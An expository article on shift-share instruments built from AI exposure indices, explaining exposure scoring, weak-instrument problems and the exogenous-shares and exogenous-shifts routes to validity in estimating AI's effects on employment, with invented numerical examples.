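# Shift-Share AI Exposure Instruments and Weak-Instrument Inference in Estimates of Automation's Labour-Market Effects

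## Why AI adoption needs an instrument, and what a shift-share instrument is

A shift-share instrument is a statistical tool for estimating cause and effect across places, occupations or firms when nobody can run an experiment. It uses the mix of industries each place started with, and what happened to those industries nationally, to predict how large a change to expect in each place. Economists have used it to study local wages, migration, trade and industrial robots. They now use it to estimate whether AI adoption raises or lowers employment and wages, and by how much. Adoption means the actual use of AI by firms or workers, which economists measure with surveys, job postings or counts of AI-related jobs.

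### Why a plain regression misleads

Regressing employment growth on AI adoption across many places gives misleading results because the adopters were different to begin with. *Execution and Evaluation* (2026), which compares occupations across US industries, reports that before 2022 the share of firms using AI ranged from 1.5 percent in agriculture to 7.1 percent in information. Across sectors, that share had a correlation of 0.92 with cloud use and 0.90 with the use of specialised software. Cloud use alone therefore accounts for about 85 percent (0.92 squared) of the variation in AI use across sectors. Comparing high-AI sectors with low-AI sectors is nearly the same as comparing digital sectors with the rest, so the estimate will attribute to AI whatever effect cloud computing had on hiring.

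Demand causes a second problem. When a town's firms have full order books, they hire more people and also have money for new software, so AI use and jobs rise together even if AI destroys some jobs. *From Exposure to Adoption* (2026), a study of generative AI in European workplaces, raises a similar concern about individual workers, since the people who take up AI may be those whose jobs were already changing.

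In symbols, leaving out control variables, the model is

$$y_i = \beta x_i + \varepsilon_i$$

where $y_i$ is employment growth in place $i$, $x_i$ is AI adoption there, $\beta$ is the effect everyone is after, and $\varepsilon_i$ collects all the other causes of employment growth. An ordinary regression recovers $\beta$ only if $x_i$ and $\varepsilon_i$ are uncorrelated. A boom raises both.

### How an instrument gets around this

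An instrument is a third variable, $z_i$, that moves adoption for reasons unconnected with the boom. It must satisfy two conditions. The first is relevance, which means that places with a higher $z$ adopt more AI. The second is the exclusion restriction, the assumption that $z$ affects employment only through AI adoption. Strictly, $z$ must also be uncorrelated with the hidden causes of employment growth, and economists usually combine this requirement with the exclusion restriction as $\mathrm{Cov}(z_i, \varepsilon_i) = 0$. Researchers can test relevance with data, but they can't check the covariance condition directly because they don't observe $\varepsilon$.

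Some invented numbers show the mechanics. Suppose that each extra percentage point of workers using AI lowers a town's employment growth by 0.2 points. Suppose also that a boom adds 4 points to AI use and, separately, 3 points to employment growth. Then take equal numbers of four kinds of town:

| Instrument | Local demand | Workers using AI (%) | Employment growth (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
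| Low | Ordinary | 6 | 2.8 |
| Low | Booming | 10 | 5.0 |
| High | Ordinary | 10 | 2.0 |
| High | Booming | 14 | 4.2 |

Regressing employment growth on AI use across all these towns gives a slope of +0.175. AI therefore appears to create jobs, even though it destroys them in this example by construction.

An economist would not see the demand column but can still average the towns by instrument. AI use averages 8 percent in the low group and 12 percent in the high group. This difference of 4 points is the first stage, the effect of the instrument on adoption. Employment growth averages 3.9 percent in the low group and 3.1 percent in the high group. This difference of −0.8 points is the reduced form, the effect of the instrument on the outcome. Dividing the reduced form by the first stage gives −0.8 / 4 = −0.2, which is the true effect, because booms are equally common in both groups and cancel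 out.

The ratio works for a simple reason. Write the first stage as $x_i = \pi z_i + u_i$ and substitute it into the model:

$$y_i = \beta\pi z_i + (\beta u_i + \varepsilon_i)$$

The reduced-form coefficient is therefore $\beta\pi$, and dividing it by $\pi$ gives $\beta$. The standard estimator, two-stage least squares (2SLS), first predicts each town's adoption from the instrument (8 or 12 here) and then regresses the outcome on the prediction. With a single instrument, the result equals the ratio exactly.

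Because the estimate is divided by the first stage, a small first stage magnifies any failure of the exclusion restriction. Suppose the high-instrument towns also lost some work to offshoring, which took another 0.4 points off their employment growth. The reduced form becomes −1.2 and the estimate −0.3, when the true effect is −0.2. If the instrument had moved adoption by only 1 point instead of 4, the same offshoring loss would have produced an estimate of −0.6.

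### The shift-share formula

Good instruments for AI adoption are hard to find, because no government hands out AI to towns by lottery. The shift-share approach builds one from industry data:

$$z_i = \sum_k s_{ik}\, g_k$$

Here $s_{ik}$ is industry $k$'s share of employment in place $i$ at the start of the period, and $g_k$ is a shift, a nationwide change in industry $k$. Each place's value is an average of the same national shifts, weighted by its own industry mix.

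This example uses two invented towns, Eastford and Milton, and three industries. Each industry's shift is the national rise, in percentage points, in the share of its workers who use AI.

| Industry | National shift | Eastford share | Milton share | Eastford: share × shift | Milton: share × shift |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Information | 20 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 6 | 2 |
| Manufacturing | 10 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 2 | 4 |
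| Hotels and restaurants | 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | | 1.00 | 1.00 | 9 | 7 |

The instrument is 9 for Eastford and 7 for Milton. Half the workers in each town are in hotels and restaurants, so this industry doesn't contribute to the gap. The whole gap comes from the fifth of workers who are in information in Eastford and in manufacturing in Milton: 0.2 × (20 − 10) = 2.

Goldsmith-Pinkham, Sorkin and Swift (2018), in *Bartik Instruments*, explain the logic with two accounting identities. The identities are stated for employment growth but also apply to AI use. A town's total change is the sum of the changes in its industries, each multiplied by that industry's share. The change in each local industry is the national change in that industry plus a local deviation. Suppose AI use in Eastford rose by 12 points, 9 of which came from the national shifts. The other 3 arose because Eastford's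 firms took up AI faster than firms in the same industries elsewhere. The instrument uses only the 9 points, because a local boom would show up in the other 3.

Researchers can always construct the instrument because its pieces are accounting identities, but Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues stress that this does not make it valid.

Many applications to AI replace the observed national shift with an AI exposure index, a score for how much an occupation's tasks overlap with what AI can do, whether or not anyone in that occupation uses it. *From Exposure to Adoption* uses cells as its units, each a broad occupation in one country. The instrument for a cell's AI use is the occupation's exposure score multiplied by the country's average adoption rate calculated without that cell. Predicted AI use is therefore high for an exposed occupation in a country where adoption is high in other occupations.

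### Where the design came from

The instrument is often named after Timothy Bartik, who in a 1991 book predicted local employment growth from local industry shares and national industry growth. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues trace the underlying arithmetic to 1957 and find an early use of it as an instrument in 1980, but Bartik was distinctive in arguing explicitly from the national component of growth. Blanchard and Katz popularised the method in 1992 with *Regional Evolutions*, a study of how US states adjust to changes in employment. They needed changes in labour demand that migration had not caused. Their estimate of the immediate unemployment response was slightly larger with the industry-mix instrument than with ordinary regression, and much less precise. Instruments typically reduce precision because they discard most of the variation in the data.

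Trade economists then used import growth as the shift. In *The China Syndrome*, Autor, Dorn and Hanson (2013) studied how Chinese imports affected 722 US commuting zones, which are clusters of counties with strong commuting ties that serve as local labour markets. They faced the same problem as the AI researcher, because strong American demand for a product can raise both imports and American employment in that industry, which hides the damage from imports. They therefore used the growth of Chinese imports to eight other rich countries in each industry as their shifts, and apportioned it to zones using employment data from ten years earlier. The first stage was strong, and a predicted increase of 1,000 dollars in imports per worker went with a measured increase of 815 dollars.

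Research on automation adopted the template almost unchanged. In *Robots and Jobs*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2020) kept the commuting zones and the local industry mix but replaced imports with advances in robotics. The design is now common in economics. In *A Practical Guide to Shift-Share Instruments*, Borusyak, Hull and Jaravel (2024) report that about an eighth of all instruments in working papers from the US National Bureau of Economic Research are explicitly shift-share.

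### What a regional estimate measures

A single country provides very few observations and many possible explanations for changes in its labour market, whereas researchers can compare 722 commuting zones with one another. The resulting estimates describe differences between zones. Autor and colleagues report that, between 2000 and 2007, the expected fall in manufacturing employment was 4.5 percent larger in a zone at the 75th percentile of exposure to Chinese imports than in one at the 25th percentile, and the expected fall in the employment rate was 0.8 percentage points larger.

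The regression estimates the gap between two places, and many national outcomes are consistent with the same gap. If AI cuts employment by 2 percent in Eastford and by 1 percent in Milton, the gap is one point. It is also one point if AI raises employment by 1 percent in Eastford and by 2 percent in Milton, although the country has then gained jobs. The regression's constant term absorbs any effect that AI has equally on every town, for instance by making services cheaper.

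The gap can also mislead when a shock in one region affects others. *The Urban-Rural Divide in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which relates regional outcomes to predicted technological exposure, lists commuting, migration and supply chains as channels through which such spillovers can bias the estimate. If Eastford's laid-off workers move to Milton and compete for jobs there, Milton is no longer a clean comparison. If workers relocated instantly, the effect would spread evenly across the country and a regional study would find nothing. Autor and colleagues thought this unlikely for trade, because earlier research had found migration to be slow and incomplete, and they detected no significant population response in the zones most exposed to imports. It is less clear whether the same holds for AI. They noted that mobility is lowest among workers without a college education, who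 are over-represented in manufacturing, whereas AI affects a good deal of office work done by more mobile graduates.

Converting a regional gap into a national total requires a model of how regions trade with and affect one another. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that one more robot per thousand workers lowers the employment-to-population ratio by 0.2 percentage points. Robohub's *How many jobs do robots really replace* gives the national effect as about 3.3 workers per robot, with some areas affected far more than others. These are the same estimate in different units. A drop of 0.2 percentage points is two lost jobs per thousand people. If about 600 of every 1,000 people have jobs, one robot per thousand workers is 0.6 robots per thousand people, and two lost jobs divided by 0.6 robots is 3.3. The 0.2 is therefore already a national figure, not the raw difference between commuting zones.

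### The two questions

A shift-share study's conclusions about AI depend partly on whether its instrument is valid. Industry mix predicts a great deal besides AI adoption. Borusyak and colleagues point out that if identification comes from the employment shares, the China study and the robot study use essentially the same instruments for different treatments. A town's industries in 1990 cannot affect its later employment only through imports and also only through robots. Because AI and cloud use have a correlation of 0.92, an instrument made from sector-level AI shifts may similarly be an instrument for digital technology in general.

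The other is whether the instrument is strong enough for ordinary confidence intervals, which extend 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate. In the example of the four kinds of town, the first stage was 4 points. If its standard error is 0.5, the plausible values run from about 3 to 5, and dividing the reduced form of −0.8 by them gives effects between roughly −0.16 and −0.26. If the instrument moves adoption by only 1 point, with the same standard error and the same true effect, the reduced form is −0.2. The first stage could then be anything from 0.02 to 1.98, and the implied effect anything from −10 to −0.1, before allowing for any noise in the reduced form. The usual interval is symmetric around a single estimate, so it describes this range badly and can be misleadingly narrow. The Anderson-Rubin test gives confidence sets that stay correct however weak the first stage is, though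 they may be very wide.

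## How AI exposure is measured and turned into an instrument

The study of Chinese imports could draw on trade records for every industry, but there is no comparable record of AI use. Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues (2021) noted in *AI and Jobs* that efforts to find out how many businesses use AI had only recently begun. Economists have therefore mostly estimated which jobs consist of work that AI could do, and used those estimates to predict where firms will adopt it.

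### Exposure and adoption

Acemoglu and colleagues define a workplace's exposure as the share of its labour, measured before AI arrives, that goes into tasks AI can now perform. If staff at a claims office spend 40 of every 100 hours reading and sorting forms, and software can now do this, the office's exposure is 0.4 whether or not it has bought the software.

AI adoption can lag far behind exposure. Sartor, Seamans and Thompson (2026), in *How exposed is work to robotics?*, cite findings that language models could complete about half of the tasks within their reach at average human quality or better, but that only 11 percent of the large American firms in the S&P 500 have integrated AI deeply. Cost, regulation and safety hold firms back, so Sartor and colleagues treat their own exposure scores as an upper bound. *From Exposure to Adoption* reports that the share of workers using generative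 AI ranges from under 3 percent in some European countries to about 25 percent in others, a much wider spread than differences in job content are likely to explain.

A high exposure score doesn't imply that jobs will disappear. A language model could suggest lines to a telemarketer during a call, or it could make the call itself. The standard indices give the telemarketer the same score in both cases.

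None of this rules out exposure as an instrument, because the first stage measures how closely exposure and adoption are related. The gap between them becomes a problem when a study has no adoption data and regresses employment directly on exposure. The coefficient is then the reduced form $\beta\pi$, and the study cannot separate the effect of AI from the rate of uptake.

### How economists score occupations

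Most of the indices start from O\*NET, a US Department of Labor database that describes each occupation by its tasks and by how much it requires each of 52 abilities, such as oral comprehension or finger dexterity.

The most widely used index comes from Felten, Raj and Seamans (2021), in *Occupational, industry, and geographic exposure to artificial intelligence*. They took ten applications of AI, including image recognition, translation and language modelling, and asked online gig workers how related each application is to each ability, on a scale from 0 to 1. Adding up the ten answers gives ability $j$ an exposure $A_j$ between 0 and 10. The score of occupation $o$ is then a weighted average:

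$$e_o = \frac{\sum_j A_j L_{jo} I_{jo}}{\sum_j L_{jo} I_{jo}}$$

where $L_{jo}$ is the level of the ability that the occupation requires and $I_{jo}$ is its importance, each divided by its maximum. For a chief executive, oral comprehension has an importance of 4.5 out of 5 and a level of 4.88 out of 7, so its weight is 0.90 × 0.70 = 0.63. Static strength has a level of zero and drops out.

The denominator changes the rankings considerably. Surgeons need many abilities and rank third of all occupations on the numerator alone, but dividing by the breadth of abilities moves them to 387th. Physicists, who rely on a narrower and mostly cognitive set, fall only from fourth to 61st. Felten and colleagues finally rescale the scores to have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one, so a negative score means below-average exposure. Genetic counsellors, financial examiners and actuaries score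 highest, and dancers score lowest.

Michael Webb's index uses patents instead of human judgement. According to *A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (Schaal, 2025), it compares the text of patents with descriptions of job tasks, so an occupation scores highly if inventors have been patenting things that resemble what its workers do.

*What Can Machines Learn, and What Does It Mean for Occupations* (Brynjolfsson, Mitchell and Rock, 2018) builds the Suitability for Machine Learning index from ratings of work activities. Crowdsourced raters judged 2,069 activities against 23 statements, on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", and the paper averages the results up to 964 occupations. The averaging leaves very little spread. Scores run from 2.78 for massage therapists to 3.90 for concierges and mechanical drafters, but the middle half of occupations lie between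 3.40 and 3.50. An error of 0.1 in an occupation's score is therefore enough to move it from the 25th to the 75th percentile.

For generative AI, the usual source of exposure scores is *GPTs are GPTs* (2023), by Eloundou, Manning, Mishkin and Rock. Human annotators and GPT-4 rated more than 19,000 O\*NET tasks, mainly on whether a language model could halve the time a task takes. The ratings measure only technical capacity and do not distinguish between helping workers and displacing them.

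Chatbot logs are the newest source of exposure scores. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, publishes data on what people use it for. Yin and Ogut (2026), in *Who Uses AI?*, explain that a classifier places each conversation and each O\*NET task description in a common vector space and assigns the conversation to the nearest task. Summing over tasks gives each occupation a share of all conversations. Microsoft's score for its Copilot assistant comes from about 200,000 conversations in September 2024. Massenkoff and McCrory's composite index weights the Eloundou task ratings by Claude conversation shares. These scores record actual use, but only by one company's chatbot users, and the sorting into tasks is rough. Yin and Ogut cite research in which more than 15 percent of ChatGPT conversations were assigned to the task "Edit written materials or documents", which appears in occupations that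 employ 1.6 percent of workers.

The indices differ considerably. Schaal reports a correlation of only 0.31 between Webb's scores and those of Felten and colleagues, so they share about a tenth of their variation. Two economists with the same data and design could therefore build quite different instruments. The choice of index also affects the instrument's relevance. Acemoglu and colleagues found that AI hiring in American job adverts clearly followed the Felten and Webb scores, but followed Suitability for Machine Learning less reliably.

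### From occupations to places

Turning occupation scores into a regional instrument takes two rounds of averaging:

$$E_i = \sum_o w_{io}\, e_o, \qquad z_l = \sum_i s_{li}\, E_i$$

Here $w_{io}$ is occupation $o$'s share of national employment in industry $i$, so $E_i$ is the average exposure of the industry's workers. The weight $s_{li}$ is industry $i$'s share of employment in place $l$. Felten and colleagues build their county scores this way, and Sartor and colleagues use the same steps to turn scores for 774 occupations into scores for 250 industries and then for 3,217 counties.

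Take an invented economy with three occupations and two industries:

| Occupation | Score | Share of insurance workers | Share of construction workers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clerks | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Managers | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Manual workers | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Industry score | | 0.70 | 0.30 |

The insurance score is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.70. Suppose Eastford's workers are split evenly between insurance and construction, while Milton has a quarter in insurance and three quarters in construction. Eastford's instrument is 0.5 × 0.70 + 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.50, and Milton's is 0.25 × 0.70 + 0.75 × 0.30 = 0.40.

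Because the two shares sum to one, the formula reduces to $z_l = 0.30 + 0.40 \times$ (insurance share), so the instrument varies only with the insurance share. A cloud-computing exposure index that gave insurance 0.9 and construction 0.1 would produce an instrument perfectly correlated with this one. With 250 industries, the index matters more because it determines which contrasts between industries count, but the instrument's variation still comes from industry mix.

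Because the instrument uses national occupation weights, any two towns with the same industry mix get the same value, however different their jobs are. Suppose that Milton's insurance employer is a call centre, with 90 percent clerks and 10 percent managers. The true exposure is 0.86 for its staff and 0.44 for the town, but the instrument stays at 0.40. Researchers accept this partly because detailed counts of occupations by industry and county are hard to get. National weights also keep local decisions out of the instrument, and Bartik used national growth for the same reason. However, they weaken the first stage, because the real differences between a call centre and a head office would have helped to predict adoption. Acemoglu and colleagues instead computed each workplace's exposure from its own mix of occupations in 2010–2012.

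An instrument for the 2010s also needs employment shares from before 2019, the year used in the published county scores of Felten and colleagues. Those scores are fine for describing exposure across the country. But American adverts for AI jobs started to rise in 2010 and accelerated around 2015, so the 2019 shares may already reflect AI's effects on local industries.

### A score without a date

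In the China study, the shift was the growth of imports in an industry between two years. $E_i$ does not measure change over a period, so insurance scores 0.70 in the example whether the outcome is employment growth in the 1990s or in the 2020s.

The earlier, 2018 version of the Felten index was closer to a dated shock because it used the measured progress of each AI application between 2010 and 2015. The 2021 version instead weighted all ten applications equally. After ChatGPT appeared, *How will Language Modelers like ChatGPT Affect Occupations and Industries?* (Felten, Raj and Seamans, 2023) set the weight of every application except language modelling to zero. Telemarketers replaced genetic counsellors at the top of the ranking, but the new scores had a correlation of 0.979 with the old ones. An instrument built from the index would therefore barely depend on which kind of AI had arrived,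 let alone when it arrived.

The researcher therefore has to supply the date, usually by multiplying the score by an indicator for the later years, $z_{lt} = z_l \times \mathrm{Post}_t$, where $\mathrm{Post}_t$ might equal one from 2023 onwards. All the variation over time then comes from that choice of year. The instrument also moves with anything else that affected the same occupations at about the same time, such as higher interest rates or the end of the pandemic hiring boom in software. Replacing the indicator with the national rate of AI use in each year makes the path over time smoother, but the path is still common to every place.

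### Recipes for the instrument

Some designs avoid the problem by using a shift that happened at a known date. The table compares five ways of building the instrument by where the shares and shifts come from.

| Recipe | Units compared | Shares | Shifts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI jobs | Local labour markets | Industry employment shares in 1980 | National growth of AI jobs by industry |
| European adoption | Local labour markets | Industry employment shares in 1990 | AI use in the same industries in the EU |
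| Exposure × adoption | Occupations within countries | Occupation's exposure score | Country's adoption rate, leaving out the cell |
| Patent text | European regions | Industry employment shares in 2010 | Similarity between industries and recent patents |
| University networks | Firms | Each university's share in past hiring | Growth in AI graduates by university |

National growth in AI jobs measures actual change over a given period, but it includes each zone's own growth. A zone that hosts half of an industry's AI specialists contributes half of the national figure, so a careful version of the instrument leaves each zone out of its own shift. Because AI jobs exist both in firms that use AI and in firms that sell it, Acemoglu and colleagues excluded information technology and professional services from their sample. Industry shares from 1980 long predate the technology, but they are a poor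 guide to a zone's industries now.

Using adoption data from Europe follows the China study, which used imports to other rich countries. A boom in American insurance shouldn't affect how many European insurers use AI, so the shift mostly reflects what the technology can do for insurers anywhere. The shift will still pick up a worldwide insurance boom. European surveys measure the level of AI use rather than its growth, but the two are almost the same for a technology that started near zero.

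*From Exposure to Adoption* uses an instrument that multiplies an occupation's exposure score by a country's adoption rate. This is a single product, whereas a standard shift-share instrument sums several. For example, suppose two occupations score 0.6 and 0.2, and adoption is 20 percent in one country and 5 percent in another. The instrument is then 12 and 3 for the more exposed occupation, and 4 and 1 for the other. If the regression controls for every occupation and every country, it uses only the difference between these differences, which is (12 − 3) − (4 − 1) = 6. Neither the exposure score nor the adoption rate then identifies the effect on its own. The estimate assumes that exposed occupations would not have changed faster in high-adoption countries for some other reason. Although the survey covers thousands of workers, they come from 35 countries, so there are only about 35 independent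 adoption rates.

In *The Employment Impact of Emerging Digital Technologies*, Prytkova, Petit and colleagues (2024) take their shifts from 190,714 families of patents filed between 2012 and 2021. A language model converts patent titles and official industry descriptions into vectors, and the closeness of the vectors measures how relevant each patent is to each industry. They sort the patents into 40 technologies, of which AI is a small part, and weight the patents by citations. For the instrument, they recompute the industry scores without European patents, so that inventors responding to European labour markets can't influence the scores. However, the variable they instrument is also a region's exposure, calculated the same way but with European patents included. The first stage therefore links one exposure score to another, which will tend to make it strong, but it can't show whether exposed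 regions adopted more technology.

Shares based on university hiring networks differ most from industry mix. Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market*, observe that firms tend to recruit from the same universities year after year. In their example, State Street hires mostly from Boston University and BNY Mellon mostly from Wharton. If Boston University starts to produce more AI graduates, adopting AI becomes cheaper for State Street than for BNY Mellon. The firm's instrument is $\sum_u h_{fu}\, G_u$, where $h_{fu}$ is university $u$'s share of firm $f$'s past hires and $G_u$ is the growth in university $u$'s AI graduates. To get an instrument for each occupation within a firm, they multiply the firm's predicted AI use by the occupation's average exposure at all other firms. Unlike the other instruments, this one shifts the cost of adoption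 directly. However, a university that produces more AI specialists probably also produces more software engineers, who could account for some of the estimated effect.

### What errors in the score do

Yin and Ogut tested how much the choice of score matters. They used a US Census Bureau survey with 13.1 million person-year observations from 2015 to 2024, and compared employment in more and less exposed occupations before and after ChatGPT's release. They ran the same regression with ten scores derived from Claude and Copilot. All ten coefficients were negative, but the largest in magnitude was 1.9 times the smallest.

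Differences in the sample could explain some of this variation, because five of the ten scores cover only about two thirds of the observations. But scores from successive releases of the Claude consumer data alone produce nearly the whole range. A one-standard-deviation increase in exposure is associated with a fall in employment of 0.12 percentage points using the earliest release and 0.22 percentage points using a release from fourteen months later.

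Yin and Ogut attribute the instability to differences in who uses AI. Computing and mathematical occupations account for 3.4 percent of American employment, 32 percent of consumer conversations with Claude and 52 percent of its business traffic. Food preparation workers account for 8.8 percent of employment and 0.7 percent of conversations. The employment coefficients were negative when Yin and Ogut used consumer conversations in the composite index and positive, though not statistically significant, when they used business conversations.

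Their correction divides each occupation's score by its over-representation on the platform, $\psi_o = f_p(o)/f(o)$, where $f_p(o)$ is the occupation's share of conversations and $f(o)$ its share of employment. This shrinks the Copilot coefficient by 42 percent, from −0.191 to −0.110, and the composite's coefficient by 93 percent, from −0.139 to −0.010, which is indistinguishable from zero.

The 93 percent probably overstates the problem. If a score is only a conversation share, dividing it by $\psi_o$ leaves $f(o)$, the occupation's size, which contains no information about AI. The composite keeps its task ratings, but its top occupations after the correction are customer service representatives, office clerks and cashiers, all very large. The coefficient may have shrunk partly because the new score partly measures size. Yin and Ogut treat the two estimates as the ends of a range. This assumes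 that the choice of tasks within occupations is skewed in the same direction as the choice of occupations, which no current data can confirm. Six of the ten scores also fail a test for different employment trends before 2022, so it is safer to read the coefficients as a measure of sensitivity than as effects of AI.

All of these regressions use the score as the explanatory variable. Yin and Ogut write the measured score as $\lambda E_o + v_o$, where $E_o$ is true exposure and $v_o$ is an error unrelated to it. The regression coefficient then tends to

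$$\frac{\beta\lambda\kappa}{\lambda^2\kappa + 1}, \qquad \kappa = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(E_o)}{\mathrm{Var}(v_o)}$$

where $\beta$ is now the effect of exposure itself. If $\lambda = 1$ and true exposure varies four times as much as the error, the estimate is 0.8 of the true effect. This is the textbook result that noise in a regressor pulls the coefficient towards zero. If the platform stretches the differences between occupations, so that $\lambda = 2$, the estimate is 0.47 of the true effect. But no positive $\lambda$ can change the sign. The opposite signs for consumer and business use must come from sampling noise, or from errors that are related to other causes of employment, such as a separate boom or slump in computing.

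Random noise in an instrument, by contrast, shrinks the first stage and the reduced form by the same proportion, so their ratio doesn't change. In the earlier example, AI use averaged 8 percent in towns with low instruments and 12 percent in towns with high ones, and employment growth averaged 3.9 and 3.1 percent. If a noisy index puts a random quarter of each group in the other one, the group labelled high averages 0.75 × 12 + 0.25 × 8 = 11 percent AI use and 3.3 percent employment growth, while the group labelled low averages 9 and 3.7 percent. The first stage falls from 4 points to 2 and the reduced form from −0.8 to −0.4, but their ratio is still −0.2, the true effect. A study that regressed employment growth directly on the noisy label would have reported −0.4 instead of −0.8.

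The noise doesn't change the estimate because it changes the numerator and the denominator by the same proportion. For the same reason, 2SLS would give the same estimate if a platform doubled every score. Random errors in measured adoption also average out within each group, which is another advantage of instruments when surveys of AI use are unreliable. However, the noise weakens the instrument. If the standard error of the first stage stays at 0.5, the ratio of the coefficient to its standard error falls from 8 to 4, and the F statistic, which is the square of that ratio, falls from 64 to 16. A slightly worse index would lower F into the range where ordinary confidence intervals fail.

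The protection disappears if the errors are related to anything else that affects jobs. With an instrument $z + e$, where $z$ itself is valid and $e$ is the error, 2SLS tends to

$$\beta + \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(e, \varepsilon)}{\mathrm{Cov}(z + e,\, x)}$$

Suppose that the towns labelled high also lost 0.2 points of employment growth to some other cause that the index wrongly counted as AI exposure. The reduced form becomes −0.6 and the estimate −0.3. Scores from chatbot logs are especially prone to this bias because their errors are correlated with computing and other well-paid office work, where employment also rises and falls for reasons unrelated to AI. These scores also measure use after the fact. If a boom in an occupation leads its workers to take up chatbots, the boom affects the score, and the instrument is no longer independent of local labour-market conditions.

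Even random error in an industry's score is correlated across regions. If the score for insurance is 0.10 too high, Eastford's instrument is 0.05 too high, Milton's is 0.025 too high, and the instrument for every other town with insurers is also too high. This can average out only across many industries whose scores have unrelated errors, so adding more towns doesn't help.

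## When an exposure instrument is valid: exogenous shares or exogenous shifts

A shift-share instrument is valid if it has no correlation with the hidden causes of employment growth, $\varepsilon_i$. Because each place's value combines its own industry shares with national shifts, this can come about in two ways. Averaging over $N$ places and changing the order of summation gives

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_i z_i\,\varepsilon_i = \sum_k g_k \left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_i s_{ik}\,\varepsilon_i\right)$$

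The term in brackets is positive if industry $k$ tends to be in places where employment would have grown unusually fast anyway, and negative if it tends to be in places where employment would have grown slowly. The exogenous-shares route requires this term to be zero for every industry, which makes the instrument valid whatever the shifts are. The exogenous-shifts route allows the terms to differ from zero, as long as the shifts are unrelated to them and there are enough industries for the positive and negative terms to cancel.

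A shift-share instrument is valid if either its shares or its shifts are exogenous. In their practical guide, Borusyak and colleagues argue that researchers should explain which property of the shares or the shifts makes the instrument valid, instead of just asserting that its covariance with the error term is zero.

### Exogenous shares

The formal condition is $\mathrm{Cov}(s_{ik}, \varepsilon_i) = 0$ for every industry $k$. When the outcome is a change in employment, this amounts to assuming parallel trends, meaning that without AI, employment would have grown equally fast in towns with many insurers and towns with few. Their levels of employment may still be very different.

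Borusyak and colleagues illustrate the idea with the Mariel boatlift, a sudden inflow of Cuban migrants to the United States. The inflow was largest, relative to population, in cities that already had many Cubans. A city's earlier Cuban share is a valid instrument for migration if the demand for migrant labour would otherwise have followed similar trends in cities with many and few Cubans. A shift-share instrument pools many such comparisons, one for each country of origin or industry.

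Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues show exactly how the pooling works. The 2SLS estimate equals

$$\hat\beta = \sum_k \alpha_k \hat\beta_k, \qquad \hat\beta_k = \frac{\sum_i s_{ik}\, y_i^{\perp}}{\sum_i s_{ik}\, x_i^{\perp}}, \qquad \alpha_k = \frac{g_k \sum_i s_{ik}\, x_i^{\perp}}{\sum_j g_j \sum_i s_{ij}\, x_i^{\perp}}$$

where $\perp$ marks what remains of a variable after removing the controls. Each $\hat\beta_k$ is the estimate a researcher would get by using industry $k$'s share alone as the instrument. The $\alpha_k$ are the Rotemberg weights, which sum to one. An industry has a large weight if its shift is far from the average and its share is closely related to local AI adoption.

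In this invented example, the shifts are differences from their average. When the shares sum to one, adding the same number to every shift changes the weights but not the estimate.

| Industry | Shift minus average | Covariance of share with AI use | Estimate from this share alone | Rotemberg weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Information | 10 | 0.30 | −0.30 | 0.625 |
| Manufacturing | −2 | −0.10 | −0.50 | 0.042 |
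| Hotels and restaurants | −8 | −0.20 | −0.20 | 0.333 |

The weight for information is 10 × 0.30 divided by the total of all three products, 4.8, which gives 0.625. The combined estimate is −0.275. If an unrelated trend makes the information estimate 0.2 too low, the combined estimate falls by 0.125. The same error in manufacturing lowers it by only 0.008. A researcher can therefore focus on the few industries with large weights and check whether places that specialise in them differ in education or were already following different trends. Some weights may be negative, in which case the combined estimate may not be a sensible average if AI's effect differs from place to place.

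Share exogeneity is a strong assumption that can fail even when shares are assigned at random. Suppose a lottery assigned insurance companies to towns, so that towns with more insurers were no different from others at the start. If insurers everywhere then moved claims processing abroad, those towns would lose more jobs, and the insurance share would be correlated with $\varepsilon_i$. Any unobserved shock that reaches places through the same shares has this effect. The guide therefore recommends "tailored" shares, which transmit shocks to the treatment but few other shocks. Industry employment shares are far from tailored, since they transmit almost anything that happens to an industry.

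### Exogenous shifts

Borusyak, Hull and Jaravel (2019), in *Quasi-Experimental Shift-Share Research Designs*, allow the shares to be endogenous to any degree. Suppose the government assigned subsidies to industries by lottery. Regions with high-skill industries may differ from other regions in many ways, but the lottery would give high-skill industries typical subsidies on average, so these regions would get typical values of the instrument.

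The argument rests on an algebraic equivalence. Changing the order of summation in the 2SLS formula gives

$$\hat\beta = \frac{\sum_i z_i\, y_i^{\perp}}{\sum_i z_i\, x_i^{\perp}} = \frac{\sum_k s_k\, g_k\, \bar y_k^{\perp}}{\sum_k s_k\, g_k\, \bar x_k^{\perp}}$$

where $s_k$ is industry $k$'s average share across places and $\bar y_k^{\perp}$ is the average outcome across places, weighted by their share of industry $k$. The right-hand side is an instrumental-variables regression with one row per industry, in which the shift itself is the instrument. A study of 722 commuting zones and 188 industries therefore gives the same estimate as a regression with 188 rows.

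The shift route requires two conditions. Shifts must be as good as randomly assigned,

$$E[g_k \mid \bar\varepsilon, s] = \mu \quad \text{for every } k,$$

so that an industry's expected shift doesn't depend on the hidden trends $\bar\varepsilon_k$ in the places where it operates. There must also be many shifts that are largely independent of one another, with no industry dominating. The usual measure of this is the effective number of shocks, $1/\sum_k s_k^2$. With 188 industries of equal size it is 188. If one industry employs 40 percent of workers and the other 187 split the rest equally, it is about 6.

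The effective number of shifts matters because even random shifts will correlate somewhat with the hidden trends by chance. This correlation is typically about one over the square root of the effective number, or 0.07 with 188 shifts and 0.4 with 6.

Shifts are rarely random outright, but they may be random among similar industries. Let $q_k$ be an industry's growth in computer investment, and suppose that the shifts are as good as random among industries with the same $q_k$. The researcher can then add the control

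$$Q_i = \sum_k s_{ik}\, q_k$$

using the same shares as in the instrument. Borusyak and colleagues show that this share-weighted control isolates the variation in shifts that is unrelated to $q_k$. A control built with shares from another year does so only approximately.

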